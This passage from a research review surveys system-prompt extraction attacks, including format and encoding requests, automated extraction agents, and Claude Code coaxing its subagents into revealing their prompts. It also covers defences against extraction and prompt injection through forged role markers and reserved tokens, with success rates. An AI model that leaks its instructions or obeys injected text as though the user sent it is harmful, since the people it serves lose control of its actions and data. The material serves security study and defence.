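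Xie and colleagues then tested 25 combinations of real agents and models. They ran each method ten times and kept the run that extracted the most text. They didn't have the true prompts, so they pooled the sentences found by all the methods and measured how many of these each method had recovered. A perfect score therefore means that the other methods found nothing more, though the prompt could still have contained other text.

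The registered tool did best in 18 of the 25 combinations. In five others, four of which used GPT-5, no method extracted anything. In the remaining two, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompts sent through the chat worked better. In one of these, Cursor, the tool recovered nothing, while the best chat prompt recovered 78% of the known sentences. Xie and colleagues suggest that Gemini filters tool calls more strictly than ordinary replies. If so, whether and how much tool calls leak more than chat replies depends on how a company trains and protects its model.

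GPT-5's results also suggest that a required parameter isn't enough by itself to extract a system prompt. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with tools that had an unnecessary parameter, such as one for the model's name. This attack had the highest average success rate of the 12 attack types in the main results, at 76.5%, and succeeded in 98.75% of cases with GPT-5. But in the tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5 leaked its system prompt in only one of five coding agents, Cline. Perhaps GPT-5 had learned that revealing a model's name is harmless and revealing a system prompt is not, and applied this distinction even when writing arguments. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different set-ups.

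A descriptive parameter name may not be enough either. Yang and colleagues used a registered tool with a parameter for the list of available tools. When the user's message said that this parameter needed every tool, Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cursor leaked the list in all 15 runs. Without that sentence, the results varied, and the model sometimes gave only a summary or the name of the tool it was calling.

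The attack on the bank assistant combined a revealing parameter name, a description of what to put there, and an instruction to call the function. The plain request inside the description could account for much of the attack's effect. To separate these causes, researchers could ask for the same system prompt in an ordinary sentence, in a JSON form with no function, and in a function where the parameter is either optional or required, running each version many times. The comparison by Xie and colleagues doesn't settle the question because it changed both the wording of the request and its position in the model's input. Their registered tool was part of the agent's configuration, while the competing requests came from the user.

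Success probably also depends on what the attacker is trying to get. Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that pasting a function definition into a message was a weak way to get harmful text from a model. Companies may have trained their models harder to refuse such text than to protect a system prompt, which would explain why the same format works better for extracting the prompt.

### Replications and newer models

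There appears to be no published replication of the pasted-definition attack by another group, no public response to it from the affected companies, and no test of it on models released in 2026. Yeung wrote about role markers and system prompts for HiddenLayer a year after the original study, but didn't repeat the fake-function test.

The independent studies support the broader finding that function arguments can leak hidden text. But they all used registered tools, which should work better than a pasted definition because the application itself presents them to the model. They also didn't test leakage on any models released after 2025.

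Xie and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a different attack, in which a malicious tool is designed to make the agent run a command. The two Claude models resisted every attempt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the command every time in three of the four agents that offered that model. Xie and colleagues credit some of the improvement to a change in Cursor and Claude Code, which now show the model only the names of outside tools at first, without their full descriptions. That change wouldn't stop a pasted definition, because the user puts the full description into the conversation.

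## What other methods reveal system prompts, and can a prompt be kept secret?

Most attempts to extract a system prompt are ordinary requests with no function definition, and they usually work. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* tested extraction prompts from open-source security communities on 200 applications from each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. Depending on the platform, between 81% and 93.5% of the applications leaked their system prompts.

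About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction not to disclose the prompt. Such instructions often fail, but to judge how much they help, we would also need to know how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had one.

### Why do models reveal their prompts?

The simplest methods ask the model to repeat its instructions, or to continue a passage that resembles the start of a system prompt. Both rely on ordinary text prediction, since the prompt is already in the model's context and copying it is an easy prediction task. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested several methods on GPT-4o with 150 system prompts. They measured the share of each prompt's distinctive keywords, such as tool names and rules, that each method recovered. Direct requests and requests for repetition recovered 17% on average, and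 continuation recovered 20%. The results varied widely, so some prompts probably leaked almost in full and others hardly at all.

Other attackers ask the model to translate its system prompt, encode it or put it in a data format. The model may complete this conversion task even though it would refuse to disclose the same text directly. A pasted function definition may work similarly, by turning the disclosure into a form to fill in.

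*Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) tested whether models that refuse to reveal a system prompt when asked directly will reveal it when asked for it in a particular format. The researchers wrote 80 system prompts containing secrets such as access keys, and kept the 46 that every model they tested refused to reveal when asked directly. They then asked for those prompts in various formats. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether each reply revealed any part of the prompt, even in paraphrase. The researchers also had gpt-oss-120b rewrite the prompts with more explicit confidentiality rules, and repeated the test.

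The table shows how often the prompts leaked before and after this rewriting. TOML is a format for settings files, and Base64 is an encoding that makes text unreadable to people but is easy to reverse.

| Model | TOML | JSON | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% → 41% | 24% → 4% | 9% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 87% → 28% | 59% → 11% | 4% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% → 7% | 37% → 7% | 4% → 2% |
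| Llama 3 8B | 87% → 61% | 67% → 57% | 9% → 4% |
| Mistral Small | 76% → 10% | 69% → 14% | 21% → 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 80% → 57% | 53% → 7% | 17% → 0% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 53% → 9% | 59% → 21% | 26% → 0% |

(Sahu and colleagues also give overall rates for structured formats, 54 to 98% before rewriting and 11 to 76% after. These seem to mix two ways of counting, so single formats are easier to compare.)

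A model that refuses a direct question about its system prompt may therefore still convert the prompt to another format. Scrambling the characters was much less effective than asking for a settings file, which fits the idea that models treat a request for a settings file as routine formatting. But JSON, also a structured format, was far less effective than TOML on GPT-4.1-mini, so structure can't be the whole explanation. Sahu and colleagues also found that adding a single word to a request could change the leak rate substantially.

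The rewritten prompts prohibited partial disclosure and gave confidentiality priority over the user's instructions. They helped Gemini 2.5 Flash a great deal and Llama 3 8B much less. The same model wrote the new rules and judged the leaks, which weakens the test. Sahu and colleagues checked the model's judgements against those of human reviewers but don't report how often the two agreed. They also chose models that answer without extended reasoning, so we can infer little from these rates about the strongest models of 2026.

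Some attackers claim to be debugging, documenting or auditing the application to give the model a reason to disclose its system prompt. Like developer-mode and policy-file prompts, these messages claim an authority that the user doesn't have. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains their effect as a conflict between models' training to be helpful and their training to follow restrictions. The evidence that a claimed purpose helps is fairly thin, though. Claude Opus 4.5 identified one such request as manipulative, and Microsoft's Phi-4 responded to a claim of authority by wrongly identifying itself as an OpenAI model. In the paper's tests, the most useful method was simply to ask the model to reflect on the guidelines it follows.

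An attacker can also assemble the prompt from partial answers to a series of questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out that a question about an assistant's guidelines is innocent, and so is a request for more precise wording. Only the whole series reveals the user's aim. Li and colleagues automated this approach with a system called ExtraHerO, which starts from a blank outline of a typical system prompt and fills in one part at a time. It uses the text it has already recovered to make the next question fit the conversation. On GPT-4o it recovered 31% of the keywords on average, compared with 20% for the best older method.

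### What did JustAsk get from 41 models?

Zheng and colleagues first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to compare its system prompt with those of its subagents, the helper agents it delegates work to. Claude Code disclosed its prompt immediately, but the subagents refused at first. The researchers then told Claude Code to try an extraction strategy, and it persuaded the subagents to disclose their prompts. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens.

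This led the researchers to build JustAsk, a code agent that extracts prompts from other models. It chooses from 14 single-message methods and 14 sequences of messages, all designed in advance by the researchers. JustAsk learns which method to try next on a particular model by giving each one a score:

average success so far + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of attempts and n is the number that used this method. The second term is large for methods that JustAsk has rarely tried, so JustAsk doesn't settle too early on the first method that works. It had up to 20 attempts per model.

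In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk against 41 commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models. They report success on all 41. A single request was enough for 33 models, while the other eight, mostly from OpenAI's GPT family, took a longer conversation. GPT-5.2-Codex took 11 turns.

Most of this success came from simple requests rather than the agent's ability to adapt. In a separate test with a known prompt and three attempts per model, a fixed catalogue of handwritten requests did better than JustAsk on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Flash, and about as well on Claude Sonnet 4. JustAsk did slightly better only on GPT-4o. On Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that made a plain request also scored higher than JustAsk when JustAsk had fewer than five attempts.

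The 100% figure also depends on a lenient definition of success. Zheng and colleagues didn't have the true prompts for most of the models, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated answers had a "consistency score" of at least 0.7. The success rate falls to 73.2% at a threshold of 0.8 and to 46.3% at 0.85. The researchers classed 68% of the recovered prompts as weak matches, containing little beyond the model's basic identity and generic commitments to be helpful, harmless and honest. Only Grok gave the actual text of a prompt.

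It isn't clear that every model had a system prompt to reveal, because Zheng and colleagues don't describe supplying one through the API. Some providers may add their own, but a model without one can still describe how it usually behaves, and may do so quite consistently.

### How does anyone know that a leak is real?

The most reliable check is to compare the output with a known prompt. Researchers can write the prompt themselves, as HiddenLayer's did for the bank assistant, and include a random string that the model couldn't guess. Comparing the rest of the text is harder, because common similarity scores can mislead. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A copy that tells the agent to refuse these tasks scores 84 out of 100 on a standard measure of word overlap, while a correct paraphrase scores 27.

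Scores based on meaning have a different problem, since system prompts tend to resemble one another. When Li and colleagues attacked an agent that operates a mobile phone, the continuation method's output scored 74% for similarity in meaning to the true prompt but contained none of its keywords. Such a score may only show that the output reads like a system prompt.

Shipped software sometimes contains the true prompt. Claude Code's prompts are in the package that users install, and people had already recovered them by decompiling it. JustAsk's version of one subagent's prompt had a similarity of 0.94 to the recovered text. Its version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 against the one that xAI, Grok's developer, had published. For two open-source coding tools, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, the scores were 0.87 and 0.67. These comparisons are much better evidence than the 41-model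 result, because they show that extraction can recover real prompts. But they can't reveal text that a company adds on its own servers.

When researchers don't have the real prompt to compare with, they rely on how well the extracted answers agree with each other. JustAsk's consistency score averages the similarity between answers to the same method and the similarity between answers to different methods. An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot has a system prompt with three specific rules: offer a 15% discount to customers who are about to leave, don't discuss last year's product recall, and pass refunds over £200 to a manager. An attacker tries two methods, twice each, on two different models.

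| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What the answers contain | The same invented text each time: "polite, honest and helpful" | Sometimes the discount rule, sometimes the recall rule |
| Similarity, same method | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Similarity, different methods | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Consistency score | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Result at a threshold of 0.7 | Success | Failure |
| True rules recovered | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

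Model A's repeated generic description counts as a successful extraction, although it reveals nothing. Model B leaked two real rules, but this counts as a failure because it leaked them at different times.

To illustrate their method, Zheng and colleagues describe two answers that contain little more than a company name and general principles. They give the answers a similarity score of 0.891 and treat this as a successful extraction "with high confidence". Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, had a consistency score of 0.77 even though it named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer depending on the method. Of the 41 models, 11 named the wrong developer at least some of the time.

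Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to known prompts. But at least some of those known prompts came from earlier extractions, and the example they print consists largely of generic principles, which a model could match just by describing itself. They acknowledge that without a known prompt, their score measures agreement, not accuracy.

The survey of 1,200 applications used a stricter procedure. Its researchers asked developers to confirm leaks where possible. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same content appeared in at least seven of ten runs and two researchers independently reviewed the logs and accepted it. Invented content could still pass the repetition check if the model produced it consistently, but a reviewer can look for details that a model would be unlikely to make up, such as an exact parameter name.

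### Longer prompts and hidden output

Many extraction studies use short prompts and let the attacker see everything the model writes. Agents often have much longer prompts and show less of their output. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by sorting their 150 prompts into five levels:

| Level | Approximate length | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 tokens | A persona |
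| 2 | 250 tokens | A persona, plus an output format or tools |
| 3 | 500 tokens | A persona, format, tools and multi-step logic |
| 4 | 600 tokens | The same as level 3, plus defences against extraction |
| 5 | Over 4,000 tokens in some cases | Prompts from real services, combining all these elements |

A basic attack on GPT-4o became less effective with each level, by all five measures. It also became less effective when software hid the model's reasoning and tool calls and showed only its final answer. Developers might make either change in an ordinary product for reasons unrelated to security, so tests on a bare chatbot probably overestimate how much an attacker would get from a complex agent.

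The test doesn't show which feature of the prompts made the difference, because length, structure and defences all increased together. Some of the level 5 prompts came from public collections of leaked prompts, so the "true" text may have been incomplete.

Li and colleagues tested six agents that operate phones, web browsers or computers. They placed questions on a web page and read whatever the agent typed into a text field. Most older methods recovered none of the system prompt's keywords, but ExtraHerO, a more persistent attack, recovered between 4% and 77%, depending on the agent. It did worst on SeeAct, a browsing agent with very long tool descriptions.

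### Defences against extraction

The simplest defence is an instruction not to reveal the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. A one-line instruction reduced the average similarity between the extracted and true prompts by 6.0%, although it rose slightly on Claude. A 2,500-character warning that listed the known extraction methods reduced the average by 18.4%.

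These small reductions may underestimate the protection, because generic text scores well on similarity. When Li and colleagues added a non-disclosure instruction, ExtraHerO's similarity score fell only from 81% to 73%, but the share of keywords it recovered fell from 50% to 15%. The instruction apparently protected many specific details, although the model still revealed the general idea of the prompt. Li and colleagues hadn't adapted ExtraHerO to get around the instruction, so a determined attacker might do better.

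Software can also check the model's replies. A simple output filter blocks text that overlaps with the system prompt, but an attacker can avoid an exact match by getting the prompt in a different form. PromptKeeper, a more elaborate system, uses statistics on how likely the model was to generate a given reply. If the statistics suggest a leak, PromptKeeper regenerates the reply with a dummy system prompt.

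A third approach removes the readable prompt. ProxyPrompt replaces it with an optimised substitute, and SysVec encodes the instructions as vectors inside the model. This leaves an attacker less text to copy, but the defender needs access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a model through an API doesn't have. In the tests that accompanied the survey of 1,200 applications, written instructions gave limited protection but preserved the applications' usefulness. PromptKeeper, SysVec and a similar method protected prompts better but made the applications less useful.

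The same researchers attribute the failure of written instructions to a shift in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. As the model starts its reply, its attention moves away from the defensive instruction and towards the attacker's request. Their defence, AREA, counteracts this shift by adding a short sequence of trained vectors after the instruction. They report that it protected about as well as the best existing methods and improved usability by more than 33% over SysVec and the similar method.

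None of this addresses an attacker who spreads the extraction over many harmless-looking questions. Nayan and colleagues designed AdvGuard for that case. It checks each message individually, then links it to the most similar earlier message in the session. If a group of linked messages looks unusually repetitive, a neural network decides whether the pattern resembles extraction or ordinary follow-up questions. In tests with mixed traffic, AdvGuard caught 91 to 100% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless traffic. With AdvGuard running, two automated attacks that adapt to the model's replies recovered an exact copy of the prompt in at most 1% of cases.

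AdvGuard reads only the user's messages, so it can't detect whether a leak has already happened. It also doesn't cover attackers who split their questions across several accounts, or requests that arrive through documents and tools. Nayan and colleagues caution that a lower measured leak rate doesn't prove that the prompt is confidential.

### Does secrecy matter?

Many security researchers think a leaked prompt helps attackers plan further attacks. It can reveal which tools an agent has, what arguments they take and when the model is supposed to refuse. The survey's researchers cite a vulnerability in the coding agent Windsurf, where attackers could use details from the prompt to misuse a tool for reading web addresses and steal configuration files.

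Li and colleagues tried to measure this advantage with a prompt injection that told GPT-4o to output a harmless phrase. It succeeded in 13% of cases without an extracted system prompt and in 41 to 77% with one. But the injections with an extracted prompt also replaced a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions with a milder request. They succeeded 41% of the time even with text from a method that recovered only 0.3% of the keywords on average, so much of the improvement probably came from the new wording. The most accurate extractions produced the highest success rate, which suggests that the extracted content helped too.

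OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It recommends keeping passwords and other credentials out of the prompt and enforcing permissions in ordinary code. If a leaked prompt reveals that administrators can edit any record, the danger is that the application relies on the model to decide who is an administrator. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of the rules just by using the application, so hiding the exact wording gains little.

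The survey supports this advice about credentials. One popular travel-planning application had a mapping service key in its prompt, and anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service at the developer's expense. Other leaked prompts contained private documents (4.7%) or developers' personal details, such as phone numbers and home addresses (2.9%). Developers can move all of this information out of the prompt.

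Developers can't remove the instructions that make the application work, though, and every leaked prompt in the survey contained some, which a competitor could use to build a copy. OWASP's advice doesn't solve this problem, because the developer wants to protect the wording itself. For a company that sells access to a carefully written prompt, defences that only make extraction slower or less complete may still be worthwhile.

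Other developers have decided they don't need secrecy. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and the prompts for Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are available in their source code. Extracting one of these reveals nothing new unless the running version differs from the published one. Publishing a prompt does let attackers study its rules, so it is safe only if no protection depends on hiding them. In one of OWASP's examples, the system prompt of a bank's chatbot gives a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If the model enforces the limit, attackers who see the prompt learn which rule to talk the model out of. The bank could safely make the limit public if its own software enforced it instead.

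## Why does text that imitates role and tool markers gain authority?

A leaked system prompt can show an attacker which tags an application treats as authoritative, as HiddenLayer found with Cursor. The markers that separate speakers are a more general target, because every chat model relies on them. Suppose an agent opens a web page that contains copies of the marker that ends a tool result and the marker that opens a user message, in that order, followed by a request. If the model acts as though the user had made the request, the attacker has succeeded at role spoofing, or making text from one role pass for text from another.

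Researchers have proposed three causes. A model may identify the speaker by writing style. It may give authority to any text that looks like the structure of a conversation. Or it may respond to the reserved token itself, which in training appeared only where a new message really began. Good evidence supports each cause, but their importance varies a lot between models.

### What copied markers add to an injection

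Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured the effect in *ChatInject* using AgentDojo, a test environment in which an agent does tasks for a user while some of its tool results contain an attacker's instruction. They used its banking, travel and Slack tasks, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out every step of the instruction. Their plain-text injection, an attention-grabbing sentence followed by the instruction, succeeded 5.18% of the time on average across six open models. When they put the sentence inside copied system markers and the instruction inside copied user markers, using each model's own template, the average rose to 32.05%.

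Fake markers raised the attack's success rate from 0.3% to 51.4% on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 1.0% to 17.2% on Llama 4 Maverick. Chang and colleagues suggest that they help most when a model's template has short, explicit role markers, and least when it has only a light separator, as Grok-2's does. The evidence is mixed. Fake markers barely helped against Grok-2 (16.5% to 17.7%) on InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading one malicious tool result. On AgentDojo, they raised the success rate against Grok-2 from 6.1% to 19.3%.

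An attacker can also forge a whole conversation. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write seven-turn dialogues in which the user gradually brings up the attacker's request and the assistant agrees to it. On average, these dialogues succeeded in about 20% of AgentDojo cases when written in plain text, with the speaker's role and a colon before each line, and in about 39% with copied markers. So both the content of the fake conversation and the markers helped on AgentDojo. On InjecAgent, the plain-text dialogue did worse on average than the bare instruction and became effective only with the markers.

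Earlier template attacks were jailbreaks, in which users distorted the format of their own conversations. ChatBug (Jiang et al., 2024) showed that a model's safety training can fail when the input departs from the template the model was trained on. Virtual Context, from the same year, inserted reserved tokens to make existing jailbreaks more effective. ChatInject differs in that a third party uses the format to impersonate the user.

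Chang and colleagues also found that one model's markers often work on another, and that they work better the more similar the two templates are. The attack even succeeded against closed models whose templates are not public, which hints that a forged marker doesn't have to match the real one exactly. But a copied marker changes how the text looks, names a speaker, and on some systems becomes a genuine reserved token. ChatInject's main comparison can't separate these effects.

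### Writing style

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that a model infers a text's role mainly from how the text sounds. When an attacker writes text that imitates a role (role spoofing), the model can mistakenly represent the text as coming from that role (role confusion).

To measure which role a model assigns to each token, Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. They took ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were the same every time, the probes could learn only what the markers changed. In ordinary conversations, user messages have user markers and also sound like user messages, so a probe trained on them could have learned either cue.

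The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. When the whole conversation was put inside user markers, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The probe had learned to detect markers, yet it responded to style, which suggests that the model represents the two similarly.

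The result also held for the kind of text that matters in prompt injection. When the researchers placed user-written text inside tool markers in 200 real conversations, its user score stayed at 76 to 88% across four open models, and its tool score never exceeded 20%.

Ye and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour by adding invented reasoning to harmful requests, in the style of the target model's own reasoning. Six OpenAI models answered at most 4% of the plain requests, but about 60% on average when the invented reasoning was added. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. When another model rephrased the invented reasoning to remove its characteristic style but keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%, and the probe's reasoning score for the forged text fell from 79% to 29%.

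Rewording a text can change more than its apparent role, so this test alone doesn't prove that role confusion caused the jailbreak. A second experiment avoids this problem by leaving the attacker's command unchanged. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 framings for one command, which told an agent to send a file of secrets to an outside server. They made 1,000 attempts with these framings and ranked the attempts by how strongly the probe classified the command as user text. Attempts in the lowest-scoring group succeeded 2% of the time, and those in the highest-scoring group succeeded 70% of the time.

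Some of those framings stated in plain words that the next text came from the user. They made up 24% of the framings but all of the top 5% by user score. A claim about who is speaking can therefore move a text towards that role inside the model, even though anyone could have typed the claim. Developer-mode prompts depend on a similar claim, though usually about a change of rules rather than a different speaker.

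Position also matters. Text scored lower as system text the further it was from the start of the stream, and adding real system markers didn't restore the score. Ye and colleagues emphasise style, but their results suggest that an attacker can control a wider set of cues.

Their probes cover only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and were trained on isolated passages instead of conversations. Edelman and colleagues later found that probes trained on whole artificial conversations detected successful role spoofing much more reliably. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, but the link between a text's perceived role and the attack's success appeared in two quite different attacks.

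### Testing content and structure separately

Edelman and colleagues separated the two cues by asking models directly who had said what. They gave a model a conversation, picked a few words that appeared in it only once, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They read the answer from the scores the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

In one version, the researchers made the content misleading without fake markers by merging several consecutive messages into one, so that a user's words might sit inside a tool result. In the other, they filled every message with random web text, which gave no clue about the speaker, and put fake markers around part of it. They tried several styles of marker and used the one that worked best on each model.

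Gemini 3.6 Flash made mistakes with fake structure but hardly ever with misleading content. GPT-5.4 tended the other way, making more mistakes with misleading content. Style alone therefore can't explain role confusion in every model, since Gemini 3.6 Flash made its mistakes where style carried no information. Edelman and colleagues warn that the results depend on how they worded the question, and that a model may use different cues in different settings.

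They also show how a small transformer could use structure in a right way and a wrong way. It has to find the role name that belongs to the latest message, so it gives each position in the stream a score and reads the role at the highest one. In simplified form:

score = recency + β × (role name + genuine marker before it + η × copied marker before it)

Each item in the brackets is 1 if present and 0 if not. The constant β is large, so recency only breaks ties. The word "tool" after a genuine marker scores 2β plus its recency. The word "user" after a copied marker scores β(1 + η) plus its recency. If η is 0, the copied marker adds nothing to the score, and the model correctly reads "tool". If η is 1, the two words tie except for recency, and the model reads "user" because it comes later.

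Ordinary training conversations contain no copied markers, so the last term is always 0 and η has no effect. The formula describes one possible mechanism. Edelman and colleagues don't claim to have found it inside commercial models.

The table shows how a model would judge each kind of message if it followed a single rule.

| How the model identifies the speaker | Ordinary message | User-style text in a tool result | Copied user markers around tool-style text | Copied markers and user-style text |
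|---|---|---|---|---|
| By content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| By any marker, genuine or copied | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| By genuine markers only | Right | Right | Right | Right |

An attacker who combines copied markers with the right style defeats both unreliable rules without needing to know which one a model follows.

Training can also move a model from one unreliable rule to the other. Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer model on artificial conversations, and at first it relied on content. They then trained it on tool results written in a user's style, paired with correct responses. The model learned to resist those attacks but became vulnerable to copied markers, which it had mostly ignored before. An attack combining both methods worked only slightly less well after this training.

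They found a similar separation in Qwen3.5-27B, an ordinary language model. Before extra training, it misidentified the speaker in every injected case. After training against misleading content, it answered all new content-only cases correctly, but it still got every case with copies of Qwen's own markers wrong and was right in 36.2% of cases with other fake markers. Training against fake markers made it right in essentially all fake-marker cases, including those with marker styles it hadn't seen, but didn't help with misleading content.

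### Comparing injected requests with genuine ones

An injection's success rate depends both on whether the model mistakes the attacker for the user and on whether it would do the task if the user asked. Some of AgentDojo's tasks are obviously suspicious, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger and then deleting the email. A model that refuses such a request may have noticed that it was forged, or it may refuse the task no matter who asks.

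Edelman and colleagues therefore measured how often each model did the attacker's task when the real user asked for it, and divided the injection's success rate by that figure. A ratio of 100% means the injected request succeeded as often as the same request from the user. For each model, they randomly chose more than 100 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo's workspace set.

| Model | Did the task when the user asked | Did the task when the injection asked | Ratio |
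|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5 refused or failed about as many of these tasks when the user requested them as when the attacker did. Its caution therefore concerned the task rather than the source of the request, and the attack's 29.7% success rate isn't evidence that the model usually recognises the forgery. The ratio of the attacker's success rate to the user's is a better measure of role confusion. That ratio is above 100%, but 100% is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that Opus 5 prefers attackers. The plain success rate still matters to someone deciding whether to use the agent, because it shows how often harm would follow.

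By default, AgentDojo formats tool results as YAML, a text format for structured data, and escapes characters that could disrupt that format. In this test, Edelman and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom than usual by allowing unescaped text, so the fake conversation kept its layout. The tokeniser still split every copied marker into ordinary tokens, so the attacker never produced a reserved token.

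A stricter version of the test covered two models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 5. With the default YAML format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, but the attack failed against Opus 5. With JSON tool output that escaped line breaks and quotation marks, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5, so escaping didn't stop the attack on either model.

In a second set of tests, Edelman and colleagues drew the user's task and the attacker's from the same pool, so that neither looked more suspicious than the other. For example, the user might ask the agent to read an email and add a meeting to the calendar, while the attacker injected a request to forward a different email. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 did the attacker's task every time, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in more than 98% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant model in these tests, at 72.5%, but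 it was among the least resistant on AgentDojo, so a good result in one set-up is weak evidence of resistance in another.

### The reserved token's own vector

Some software for running open models lets an attacker put genuine reserved tokens into the model's input. vLLM, a common choice, converts a marker typed inside a tool result into the real token. Other settings prevent this. Depending on the settings, the marker that opens a message on Qwen3 can arrive as one reserved token or as six ordinary ones, and the text logs look identical either way.

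Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured the effect of the reserved token separately from that of the marker's appearance. They took tool results from InjecAgent and added a forged block that ended the tool message, opened a system message containing the attacker's instruction, and opened a new user message. They ran each case twice, once with the markers as reserved tokens and once with the markers split into ordinary tokens.

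Splitting the markers also makes the input 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might affect the model regardless of what the tokens mean. Zhan and colleagues therefore added a control that keeps the reserved tokens but splits ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result, until the two inputs have exactly the same number of tokens. They call the difference the identity gap:

identity gap = success rate with reserved tokens, at matched token count − success rate with split markers

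The table gives the results for 400 cases in which the attacker wanted the agent to call a harmful tool. In the plain-text version, ordinary labels such as "System:" replaced the markers.

| Model | Reserved tokens, matched count | Split markers | Plain-text labels | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
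| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |

On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded in about 391 of the 400 cases with reserved tokens and about 159 with split markers, although the characters were identical. Without the length control, the attack with reserved tokens succeeded 98.2% of the time, so the extra tokens made almost no difference. Split markers did worse than plain labels, so on this model the benefit of copying the template evidently came entirely from the reserved tokens, not from the markers' appearance.

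The results for Qwen3-8B were very different, as splitting the markers lowered the attack's success rate by only 8 points, still about 55 points above the rate for plain labels. Qwen3-8B was sensitive to the markers' spelling, and capitalizing the first letter of each split marker lowered the success rate by 39 points. The same change moved the rate by less than 10 points in either direction on the other models in that comparison.

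Qwen3-8B's reasoning helps explain this. The model normally writes out some reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this off, success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved tokens rose slightly, so the gap grew to about 50 percentage points. It seems that Qwen3-8B often needs its reasoning to infer from split markers that a new message has apparently begun. With the reserved token, it follows the instruction without that step.

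Zhan and colleagues next tested what gives the token its authority. A model receives each token as a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The researchers kept the input the same length and replaced only the vectors at the positions of the forged markers.

| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own reserved vector | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| The vector of a different reserved token | 96.1% | 86.9% |
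| The vector of the most similar ordinary token | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| The average of the vectors for the marker's pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |

Zhan and colleagues used replacement reserved tokens that don't mark the start of a message. On Llama-3.1, the replacement was the token that introduces a built-in tool call. It worked almost as well, which suggests that the model responds to a fairly general boundary signal. An ordinary token with a similar vector also had the full effect on Llama-3.1, so the authority comes from the vector rather than the token's official status. Attackers can search for such tokens, which matters for defences. The Qwen3-8B results are harder to interpret because the gap was small to begin with.

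Other tests also suggest that the boundary matters more than the rank of the role it marks. When the forged message was labeled as coming from the user instead of the system, the identity gap changed by at most 3 points on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B. On GLM-4.5 it shrank by 25 points, so this isn't true of every model.

Markers for tool calls and tool results gain authority in the same way, but less than role markers do. Zhan and colleagues used only tool markers to forge a block that ended the current tool result and opened a fake second one. On four models, using genuine tool markers instead of split ones raised the block's success rate by 9 to 20 points. On every model, its success rate was 18 to 51 points lower than that of the forged system message.

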